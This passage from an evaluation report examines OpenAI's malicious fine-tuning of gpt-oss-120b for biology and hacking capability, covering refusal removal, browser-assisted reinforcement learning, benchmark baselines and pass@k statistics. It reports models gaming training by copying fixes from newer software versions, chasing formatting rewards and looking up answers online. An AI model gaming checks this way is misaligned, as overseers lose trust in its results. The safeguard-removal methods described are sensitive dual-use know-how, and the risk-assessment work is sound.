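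An adversary with the weights can also use the original and trained models together. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 competition problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the answers but used the trained model's top word wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain.

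With 256 attempts, the original and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the original fell just short of significance. Each attempt with the combination also takes more compute, because both models have to run at once. An evaluator who tested only the trained model would still have missed the best result. If an adversary can make many attempts and recognise a success, it makes sense to test the original model too, with its refusals removed, because it may solve more problems than the trained one.

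### Diminishing returns

In most of these experiments, the starting model had done little or no reinforcement learning. But gpt-oss had already done a great deal on a broad range of tasks, so Wallace and colleagues expected their additional training to bring improvements in specific areas rather than dramatic changes in general ability.

One reason to expect smaller gains is that successful training leaves fewer tasks the model can learn much from. If the model solves a task half the time, a group of eight attempts almost always includes both successes and failures. Once it solves the task 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups include both. After long training on a fixed set of tasks, there will be many that the model nearly always solves or never solves, and it learns little from either kind.

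Training also tends to make a model's attempts more alike. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 16 answers from the original model had 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ enough to earn different rewards. Feng and colleagues based a defence on this, training models to give less varied responses to harmful requests so that an attacker's training would have less variation in reward to learn from.

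Researchers have also fitted curves to the results of longer runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

where R₀ is the score at the start, C is the computing power spent on training, and A is the score that the run would approach with unlimited computing power. C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, doubling the computing power from C_mid raises the share of the possible gain from 50% to 67%. The next two doublings raise it to 80% and then 89%, so each one costs twice as much as the last and adds less.

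In DeepSeek's experiments, a second round of reinforcement learning helped less than the first. NVIDIA also found that the gains from ProRL eventually levelled off.

But a model can be near the top of the curve on one task and near the bottom on another. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that improvement is slow near the bottom and top of the curve and fastest in between. Small gains from a short run could therefore mean either that the model has little left to learn or that it has barely begun. The argument for diminishing returns is strongest for skills that gpt-oss had already practised, such as general reasoning and using tools, and weaker for a specialised skill that its earlier training hardly covered.

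The score at which training levels off can also change. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows that one training method can improve a model faster than another but level off at a lower score, so an evaluator who compares methods in short runs may pick the wrong one. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, training seemed to have levelled off at an accuracy of 30.0%. When the researchers restarted it with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), accuracy rose to 40.8% over another 2,000 steps. NVIDIA responded to a plateau in its own training by having the model make more attempts at each problem, which makes each group of attempts more likely to include a rare success.

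## Reinforcement learning with a web browser: the biology test

OpenAI's biology run on gpt-oss-120b combined reinforcement learning with a web browser and specialist data. Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before its normal training ended. OpenAI had already trained the model to call one function to search the web and another to open a page. The team focused on improving the model's browsing because browsing had substantially raised scores on biology-risk tests in OpenAI's earlier work.

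During the run, the model wrote its reasoning, made a browsing call, received the result and continued reasoning. The training was end-to-end, so the reward for an answer shaped how the model searched as well as how it reasoned.

The training data came from five sources:

- **Public question sets.** These were the biology questions from GPQA, the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge), the Cloning Scenarios from LAB-Bench (a collection of biology research tasks), and BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols.
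- **OpenAI's internal sets.** One covered biology translation and another, built with Gryphon Scientific, covered brainstorming about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely gets written down. Others had multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry.
- **Browsing tasks from Deep Research**, OpenAI's tool for researching a question across many websites.
- **Synthetic protocols with planted errors**, which the model had to find.
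- **The anti-refusal training data.**

The Deep Research tasks taught general search skills. According to OpenAI's description of the tool, some tasks had a single correct answer, and others were open-ended and came with a grading rubric. A reasoning model graded the answers to both kinds.

Some of the training data closely resembled the tests. ProtocolQA, one of the main tests, comes from LAB-Bench, as do the Cloning Scenarios. Gryphon Scientific helped build both the tacit-knowledge training set and the tacit-knowledge test. The model may therefore have learned the style of the questions, which would raise its scores without making it much more useful in a laboratory. For a worst-case estimate, overestimating the model's abilities is safer than underestimating them.

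### Why the team targeted protocol debugging

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that the model fell furthest below human experts at debugging protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. Debugging a protocol means working out which step made an experiment fail.

It was also the skill most likely to affect OpenAI's risk rating. METR noted that o3, a closed model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Fine-tuning gpt-oss to expert level on ProtocolQA would remove an important reason for rating the model below High. METR therefore recommended training on data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors.

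The team made this dataset by having o3 insert mistakes into real protocols from the internet. This suits reinforcement learning because a grader can check the model's answer against the known location of each mistake. The team could also produce many examples without asking a biologist to write each one. But the dataset contains only the kinds of mistakes that o3 could produce, and o3 was worse than experts at debugging. Real experiments can also fail for reasons that don't appear in the protocol, such as a contaminated sample.

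The external reviewers also questioned ProtocolQA. METR reports that an earlier version overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problems and retested all the models. One recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA in decisions about the High threshold, because it covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that dropping it would leave a major gap in what the tests measured. It also responded to the review by adding a second debugging test, TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online.

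### The tests and their human baselines

One of OpenAI's four in-house tests was Gryphon Free Response, on which the model scored above the 20% expert baseline once it stopped refusing. The table describes the other three, along with four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from biotechnology.

| Test | What it asks for | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answers on how to fix serious errors in 108 questions about common published protocols | 54%, with a median expert score of 42% |
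| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice answers that usually require contacts in the field or hands-on experience | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers on errors in 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answers to 101 text-only questions about problems in virology experiments | 22% expert average on the original version, which includes images |
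| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens | None given in the study |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answers to 200 questions on basic laboratory methods | None given in the study |
| World-Class Biology | Written answers to 70 questions that only a few specialists could answer | None given in the study |

The first three SecureBio tests require the model to select every correct option, which makes it much harder to guess correctly. A random guess on a question with five true-or-false statements has about a 3% chance of being right, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question.

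For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down protocols they had personally used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They described what would happen if someone carried out a step wrongly, and wrote three questions about each protocol. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. The 36.4% baseline is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. With 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score, so the baseline depends heavily on a few individuals.

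OpenAI's two documents describe the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA differently. Wallace and colleagues call it the accuracy of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI's model card calls it the "consensus expert baseline", which would be the score of the group's agreed answers. These measures can differ a lot. On Tacit Knowledge, the 80th-percentile score is 63% and the consensus score is 80%. The paper's description seems more likely to be correct, because a consensus is hard to define when 19 scientists write their own answers. The discrepancy doesn't affect the verdict on gpt-oss, which scored below even the median expert's 42%.

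The choice of baseline matters more on Tacit Knowledge. According to the model card, every model in the comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert but none matched the experts' consensus, so the same score could count as above or below expert level. METR counted three tests on which o3 had outperformed the experts, presumably using the 80th-percentile baseline for this one.

### How the fine-tuned model scored

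After all the training, gpt-oss still scored below the experts on both debugging tests. It scored one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge and below it on the other three in-house tests, according to Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so these results were evidence that gpt-oss was below High too. The margin may have been small, however, because OpenAI was already treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

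The model card instead ranks o3 first on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues tested the near-final checkpoint, while the card reports results for the release version. They warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable. A one-point lead could disappear with a change of checkpoint or by chance.

The documents also use different virology tests. The model card reports results on 350 questions from SecureBio, on which humans averaged 40% and every model scored higher. The paper uses the text-only part of SecureBio's updated test. The 40% baseline comes from the older questions, so the paper's scores should not be compared with it.

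On the paper's four SecureBio tests, which used short questions, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. SecureBio also ran longer design tasks, had the models carry out tasks as agents, and questioned them by hand. In this wider assessment, gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", according to the model card.

### What each change contributed

Wallace and colleagues present their scores as bar charts with 95% confidence intervals. An unofficial online summary of the study by Wallace and colleagues, apparently machine-made, gives the following readings of the bars, in per cent, without the intervals:

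| Version | Tacit Knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browser added | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, with refusals removed and a browser | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

These readings are approximate. They fit the paper's written results on the two debugging tests, but on Tacit Knowledge, o3 is about one point ahead of gpt-oss in the readings and one point behind in the paper's text.

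Removing refusals made little difference on these tests, whose questions the released model rarely refused. On Gryphon Free Response, according to the same summary, removing refusals accounted for about 63 of the final 72 points. The browser gave the largest gain on Tacit Knowledge, about 8 points, and the biology training then added less than 1. On ProtocolQA, the training added about 3 points, which still left the model well below o3 and the experts.

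This agrees with Wallace and colleagues' view that most of the improvement comes from removing refusals and adding browsing. The exact split is less certain, because the "browser added" row may combine the effect of having a browser with the effect of being trained to use it.

The gains on the debugging tests are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. A score of p on n independent questions has a 95% margin of error of roughly

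1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points for a score of 25% on TroubleshootingBench's 52 questions, and about 8 points for a score of 28% on ProtocolQA's 108 questions. Comparing two versions on the same questions, with several attempts at each, can be more precise. Even so, a gain of 1 to 3 points is weak evidence that the biology training improved debugging at all.

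Browsing probably helped most on Tacit Knowledge because gpt-oss lacks factual knowledge. OpenAI reports that, without a browser, the released model gave correct answers to 16.8% of questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and wrong answers to 78.2%. A search can supply a missing fact or identify the researcher behind an obscure paper. It is less useful for working out why an experiment failed, especially when the protocol is not online. Tools likewise helped the released model unevenly on general tests, raising its score from 14.9% to 19.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, but by less than one point on GPQA Diamond.

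A model with a browser can also inflate its score by finding the test answers online. OpenAI blocked websites that might contain them, including protocols.io, a site where scientists share laboratory methods. It also used a classifier to flag possible cheating on ProtocolQA, and staff reviewed every flagged attempt. This makes the score a better measure of the model's own debugging skill. But someone trying to fix a published protocol could look up the correct version, so testing with these sites blocked may understate how much help a model with a browser could give.

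Other studies have also found that the gain depends on what the model lacked. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The modified models showed substantially more dangerous capabilities on biochemical and cyber tests. The gap between the original and modified versions grew with model size, because larger models have more capabilities for refusals to hide.

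*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested models on designing biological mutations, first without tools and then with them. Tools markedly raised the models' risk scores, and repeated rounds of feedback helped most where a model started out weak. Claude Opus 5 started at 0.378 and gained only 0.004 from the repeated feedback. According to the paper, scores converge on a limit set by the tools, so a model already near that limit has little to gain from more feedback. The benchmark uses its own risk score, so its gains can't be compared directly with those of gpt-oss.

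Extra training may matter more when a model has seen little relevant data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied models trained on biological data rather than ordinary text. It found that fine-tuning might restore harmful capabilities that developers had tried to prevent by leaving dangerous data out of the original training. The small gain from biology training on gpt-oss therefore doesn't show that such training will always add little.

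### From test scores to help in a laboratory

Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model can recognise a good answer, but someone in a laboratory has no list of options to choose from. This is one reason OpenAI turned ProtocolQA into a short-answer test, which it considers harder and more realistic. By the unofficial readings, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 76% on the multiple-choice Tacit Knowledge test but only about 26% on TroubleshootingBench. The format explains only part of this difference, because the two tests also contain different questions. Still, the higher score alone would have been misleading about the model's practical skill.

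Harmless tasks are reasonable stand-ins for dangerous ones because both require many of the same skills. A model that can't find a serious error in a common protocol is unlikely to be a reliable guide to a more difficult procedure. But finding the error shows only that the model can solve a written problem. In a real laboratory, somebody has to notice what went wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the correction by hand.

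The comparison with experts creates another problem. The High threshold concerns help to novices, so the relevant quantity is

uplift = (novice's result with the model) − (novice's result with the tools of 2021)

None of OpenAI's human baselines measures how well a novice does alone or with the model's help. An expert at the 80th percentile gets 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, or about 19 of 52 questions. The fine-tuned gpt-oss gets about 13, which could still be much better than a novice working alone. But the model might give a novice little help, because the novice might be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

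*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices directly, giving them access to several models over extended periods. The paper criticises most earlier biology benchmarks for relying on a single question and answer, because an adversary could combine what different models provide. The study comes closer to measuring uplift, but its tasks are done on a computer, so they don't test physical laboratory skills.

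In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 on updated versions of the four tests used for gpt-oss. The model ranked above the human experts on all four, even though it scored only between 52.0% and 64.7%.

Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They found the model's scientific reasoning strong, but it sometimes misread publications and made claims that the cited paper did not support. It kept repeating these false conclusions until the expert pointed out the mistake, which a novice might not have been able to do.

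## Reinforcement learning with a terminal: the cybersecurity test

In their second malicious fine-tuning run, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as good as possible at hacking. They trained it on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which the player has to recover a hidden string called a flag. Getting the flag might mean breaking a weak cipher, working out what a program does without its source code, or exploiting a faulty website. The training made little difference to gpt-oss, although other groups have reported large gains from training other open models on security tasks.

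### The training and test tasks

The challenges came from public competitions such as CSAW, SekaiCTF and Google CTF. OpenAI's staff had sorted most of them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. The 264 training challenges were the high-school and collegiate ones plus an unsorted group. The team kept the professional challenges for the final test. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training, after removing the challenges that overlapped with their other sets.

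The model worked inside a container, an isolated software environment, with a Linux terminal and common security-testing tools. In each attempt, it alternated between reasoning, running commands and reading their output. It could also use a web browser.

The hardest test was a set of five simulated networks, which OpenAI calls cyber ranges. The model starts each one with a goal and a login key, and has to plan an operation, find weaknesses and combine several of them in the right order, whereas a CTF challenge usually involves a single program or website. All five ranges are simpler than a real company's network, and OpenAI rated four of them easy and one, a simulated online retailer, medium.

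OpenAI had no human scores for these tests, but Wallace and colleagues expected that a professional could solve all five ranges and most of the CTF challenges. They considered a low score strong evidence that the model lacked skills needed to carry out attacks on its own, but a high score would not have proved that it met OpenAI's High threshold.

### Keeping the solutions out of reach

People often publish their solutions to CTF challenges, so a model with a browser could cheat by looking them up, as it could in the biology tests. Cheating would also spoil the training, because the algorithm would reinforce searching for solutions instead of working them out.

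To stop the model from using its browser to cheat, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search the web for sites containing solutions or source code for each challenge, repeated the search a few times, and blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page that contained the correct flag. They blocked pages that mentioned the challenge by name too, except for a few challenges whose names were ordinary security terms. They saw no cases of this kind of cheating.

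*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much published solutions can help. The researchers found matching solutions for 150 of 658 other challenges, removed the flags from the solutions, and gave the models one solution per challenge as a hint. Six models solved an average of 217 challenges with this help and 168 without it. The extra 49 equal about a third of the challenges that had a solution, even though the models still had to obtain the flags themselves.

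As in the biology tests, the blocklist may have made browsing less useful than it would be to an adversary, because sites blocked for hosting solutions may also explain general techniques.

A model can also find leaked answers without a search engine. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that some models being trained to repair software downloaded a newer version of the program and copied the fix. Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted later versions from the project's history and removed leftover files that could reveal the answer. It then had a separate AI agent look for remaining leaks and fixed what the agent found, repeating this until the agent found no more. Xiaomi also checked attempts during training and gave confirmed cheats a reward of zero. Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final runs.

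### The results

On the professional challenges, the trained gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. According to OpenAI's model card, the trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3. Both documents use pass@12, which OpenAI estimated from 16 attempts at each challenge.

The paper's intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Wallace and colleagues call them 95% intervals, but they describe taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of resampled scores, which would give 90% intervals. They also resampled the attempts at each challenge but not the challenges, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges.

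No model, including o3, solved any of the five ranges unaided. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test. A model that succeeded 10% of the time would fail all 30 about 4% of the time, so these results are stronger evidence against reliable success on a given range than against occasional success.

The two documents disagree about whether any model succeeded when given hints, in the form of a rough plan for reaching the goal. The paper says that every model scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that hints led to some successes. The model card says that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". The difference in gpt-oss checkpoints doesn't obviously explain a disagreement about every model. It would be useful to know which is right. If a rough plan is enough for success, the models mainly lack planning, which a person with some expertise could supply. If a plan doesn't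 help, the models also have trouble carrying out the steps.

Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning. They ran a stronger model, an internal predecessor of o3, on the high-school and unsorted challenges, kept its successful attempts, and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded each message in its own style, in case unfamiliar phrasing was making the examples harder to learn from. Neither version improved gpt-oss's scores.

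### Why the training added so little

The two changes that had helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding a browser, did little for hacking. The original gpt-oss didn't refuse these tasks. According to an automated classifier, the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time. If that 4% is a share of all attempts, browsing helped in about 15% of the attempts where the model tried it.

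Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues observed had little to do with security knowledge. The model misjudged how long a command could run before the system stopped it, or wasted time on slow commands. It sometimes guessed the flag instead of continuing to work, dropped promising approaches too early, made mistakes in its tool calls, and underused hints in the ranges. Because the model had already been trained in such general skills, the team was not surprised that training on hacking challenges added little.

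More training might still fix these kinds of weakness. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million and $0.9 million on reinforcement learning for its two main models. About two-thirds of the tasks were coding and only 4% were cybersecurity. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, the larger model's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% and the smaller one's from 48.7% to 65.7%. These results show that broad training as an agent can still bring large gains at a cost within reach of OpenAI's assumed adversary, though they don't show how much gpt-oss would have improved, because its earlier training was different. The gpt-oss run was narrower and used 264 hacking challenges.

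The choice of pass@12 may also have hidden some improvement. Suppose training doubles the model's success rate on a challenge from 20% to 40%. That would make a big difference to an attacker who gets only one attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts would rise only from 93% to 99.8%, so the benchmark score would barely change. This matters much more for challenges the model already solves fairly often than for those it almost never solves.

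### Larger gains on other models

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than gpt-oss. Their program, Random-Crypto, generated 5,000 cryptography challenges for training, with new keys, flags and background stories. The model could run Python code up to four times per attempt. They trained it with GRPO, described earlier, in groups of eight attempts. They used only the easy challenges because the model solved harder ones so rarely that it learned to collect the small rewards for correct formatting instead.

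In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), Normann, Happe and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on Linux privilege escalation, in which a user with limited access to a computer tries to gain full control of it. They first trained the model on 2,000 successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger open-weight model, and then used reinforcement learning. The final test had 12 scenarios, each run ten times. The researchers generated separate training environments that excluded the test's passwords, file locations and other specific details, so the model could not succeed by memorising them.

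Xiaomi also trained Qwen3.5-9B in two stages as an experiment. The company first fine-tuned the model on coding, general office, visual design and security examples generated by the larger MiMo models. It then trained a copy with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security tasks, each of which required the model to reproduce a known software flaw. A program checked whether the model had triggered the right flaw in the right place.

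Two further studies used only supervised fine-tuning. *CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo and colleagues) fine-tuned on 486 successful attempts by two larger open models at 274 working challenges. The earlier *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated training examples without any working challenges. One copy of a language model played the contestant and another imitated the terminal. The second copy had access to a published solution, so it could produce plausible output and offer occasional hints. This produced 9,464 examples short enough to use.

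The table gives the scores in per cent. The tests and scoring methods differ, so the numbers are best compared within a row.

| Study | Starting model | Test | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | New cryptography challenges, eight attempts | 10 or 35 | Not used | 88 to 90 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | 323 CTF challenges, one attempt | 22.0 | 33.4 | Not used |
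| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | The same 323 challenges, one attempt | 22.0 | 31.9 | Not used |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 12 Linux scenarios, up to 20 rounds | 40.8 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Qwen3.5-9B | Reproducing known software flaws | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |

Muzsai and colleagues give the starting score as 35% in their text, but their tables imply 10%. The gain is large either way.

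*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), a review of AI systems that look for weaknesses in computer networks, concludes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards brings the strongest gains. In the two studies that used both methods, though, supervised training raised scores more than the reinforcement learning that followed, by 38 points compared with 14 for Normann and colleagues, and 26 compared with 16 for Xiaomi. This doesn't show that supervised training is the better method, because the first stage had more room for improvement. Supervised training may also have made the second stage possible, since reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. The survey identifies the rarity of successful attacks in realistic settings as the main open problem for this kind of reinforcement learning. It also describes a version of Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on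 1,000 worked examples, that completed 72.72% of the tasks in the AutoPenBench benchmark, more than twice the original model's score.

### Do weaker models gain more?

Within the same study, gains from security training don't follow a simple pattern by model size. This weakens one possible explanation for why these models improved and gpt-oss didn't, which is that weaker models gain more. In CTF-Dojo, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters started at 13.3%, 20.1% and 22.0% and gained 5.6, 5.6 and 9.9 percentage points, so the strongest model gained the most. In Cyber-Zero, the same three models gained 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 points. For the older Qwen2.5 models, the middle size gained the most and the largest gained the least.

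The gain from fine-tuning seems to depend more on which skills a model lacks than on its overall score. The largest gain in Cyber-Zero came from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for software engineering. It solved none of the security challenges at first, because it failed to follow the instructions, but solved 16.7% after fine-tuning. Muzsai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their training run. The share of answers in the correct format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50 steps. The share of attempts in which the model's code ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. The success rate rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run. So part of the early improvement was in basic skills that gpt-oss probably already had from its long training in using tools.

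The strength of the teacher may also explain why supervised training did not improve gpt-oss. In the two studies by Zhuo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3-0324 supplied most or all of the examples. It solved 30.3% of the test challenges, compared with 13.3% for Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B had a lot to learn from it. The teacher for gpt-oss was a predecessor of o3, which was only a few points ahead of gpt-oss on the professional challenges. A shortage of training challenges is a less convincing explanation, since CTF-Dojo's examples came from 274 challenges and OpenAI had 264.

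The studies also differed in how closely their tests resembled the training. Muzsai and colleagues generated their training and test challenges with the same program. Xiaomi's test tasks followed the same distribution as its training tasks. Normann and colleagues tested their model on 12 scenarios, ten of which belonged to families it had practised, although the details were new. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on easier challenges and tested it on professional ones, which was a harder test of whether the skill carried over.

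Gains were smaller on less familiar tasks. The model that Normann and colleagues trained failed only on the one family of scenarios they had deliberately left out of training. Its overall score implies that it succeeded in two of ten runs on that family and in all 110 other runs. On picoCTF, a set of 120 varied challenges, Muzsai and colleagues' best versions gained 11 percentage points and another version gained only 1. But 95 of those challenges came with files that their system could not handle well, which limited how much it could improve.

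A model can also score high on one kind of security task and low on a closely related one. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash scores 95.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, but 6.0% on ExploitGym, which requires turning a flaw into a working attack. A model that has improved greatly at reproducing flaws may therefore still be far from OpenAI's High threshold.

These results suggest that a worst-case estimate should treat narrow and broad skills separately. An adversary who wants a model to learn one specific skill, and can generate thousands of automatically checked practice tasks, might improve it much more than gpt-oss improved on the professional challenges. That would be a serious problem if that skill alone could cause harm. Training on a single skill would help less with an attack on a well-defended network, which would require many skills.

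### How the scaffold changes the score

A model's hacking score also depends on the tools and working loop around it. Muzsai and colleagues tested five models on their 50 cryptography challenges, with and without the ability to run Python. With eight attempts at each challenge, the score of o3, the strongest model, rose from 32% to 92% with Python, while GPT-4.1 rose only from 26% to 34% and Llama-3.1-8B from 2% to 10%. The comparison exaggerates the tool's effect on o3, because the researchers also allowed longer outputs when the models had Python, and the shorter limit had cut off some of o3's reasoning.

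The number of steps a scaffold allows can change which model scores higher. Normann and colleagues counted one call to the model, plus any commands it issued, as a round. With a limit of five rounds, their small model succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 66.7%. With a limit of 20, Claude succeeded in every run and the small model in 93.3%. They had rewarded their model for finishing quickly as well as for succeeding, which probably helped it under the tighter limit. A similar reward might have helped gpt-oss use its time better.

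Coding tests show how scaffolds can distort estimates of what training adds. *MiMo-V2.6* compares one model in seven scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Before any of Xiaomi's training, Qwen3.5-9B scored between 36.4% and 60.6%, depending on the scaffold. After supervised training and reinforcement learning in several scaffolds, it scored between 61.1% and 67.9%. The gain was 28.7 points in the scaffold where the original model did worst and 6.1 points in the one where it did best. Much of the larger gain probably came from learning to work with that scaffold rather than from new coding ability. A poorly matched scaffold could inflate the apparent gain from security training in the same way, by making the starting score too low. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, cites evidence that minor scaffold changes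 can reverse the ranking of models at using tools.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss basic scaffolds, with little more than a terminal and a browser. They acknowledge that earlier studies had improved hacking performance with more elaborate scaffolds that track progress and pass parts of the task to other agents. Such a scaffold could stop a command that had run too long or return to an approach the model had abandoned, which would address some of the most common failures of gpt-oss without further training.

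## Repeated attempts and best-of-k selection

After training a model and building its scaffold, an adversary can still run it on the same task many times. How much this helps depends on how the adversary chooses which attempt to use. Three procedures with similar names rest on different assumptions about this choice.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so an adversary gets the full benefit only with a perfect verifier. Such a verifier accepts every success and rejects every failure, as the flag does in a capture-the-flag challenge. In best-of-k, a selector such as a scoring model ranks k finished attempts and the adversary uses the top one, which may be wrong even if another attempt is correct. In internal best-of-k, the model proposes k possible next steps partway through a task, picks one and continues, so it produces only one finished attempt.

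Wallace and colleagues measured pass@k and tried internal best-of-k on OpenAI's hacking challenges. They list their pass@k results under the heading "Best-of-K Evaluation", which adds to the confusion between the two terms. For the same k attempts, best-of-k can never score higher than pass@k, because a selector can only pick a successful attempt if at least one of the k attempts succeeded.

### Measuring pass@k

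An evaluator could run k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to run n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The evaluator then works out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would have included a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average of the estimates for all tasks. If the attempts are independent, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment.

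OpenAI used 16 attempts and k = 12. If only one attempt succeeds, 455 of the 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts from 16 leave it out, so pass@12 is 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%.

| Successes in 16 attempts | Estimated pass@1 | Estimated pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% |

When pass@12 is estimated from 16 attempts, a single success raises a challenge's score from 0 to 75%. If the model's true success rate is one in 16, its pass@12 is 54%, but 36% of the time an evaluator would see no successes in 16 attempts and record a zero. These errors average out over a large set of challenges but can matter on a small one.

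Pass@12 can also reverse a ranking based on single attempts. A model that solves half the challenges on every attempt and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@12. A model that solves every challenge once in 16 attempts scores 6.25% on pass@1 and 75% on pass@12.

Evaluators do not use a standard value of k. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 3 attempts for Cybench, 10 for a joint British and American government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A higher score may simply reflect a larger k.

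### OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach a pass@k of 75% on the professional challenges. They fitted this curve to its scores, written here with 1 as a perfect score:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

In this formula, p is the success rate of one attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. When α is lower, k attempts are equivalent to only k^α independent ones, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

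The paper doesn't give the fitted values of p and α. If p were 0.2 and the attempts were independent, the model would reach 74% after six attempts and 79% after seven. For it to need 367 attempts to reach that range, α would have to be about 0.31. At that value, 12 attempts are equivalent to about two independent ones, and 100 to about four.

The estimate is very sensitive to α. With p still at 0.2, the number of attempts would fall to about 215 if α were 0.34 and rise to about 680 if α were 0.28. If the curve is based on the same 16 attempts per challenge as the main scores, OpenAI was extrapolating to 23 times as many attempts as it had observed. The estimator can't be used to check the result, because it is undefined when k is larger than n.

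Wallace and colleagues call their method naive. They chose the formula partly because it approaches 100% as attempts increase. This assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If the model lacks a skill that some challenges require, even thousands of attempts might not be enough to solve them.

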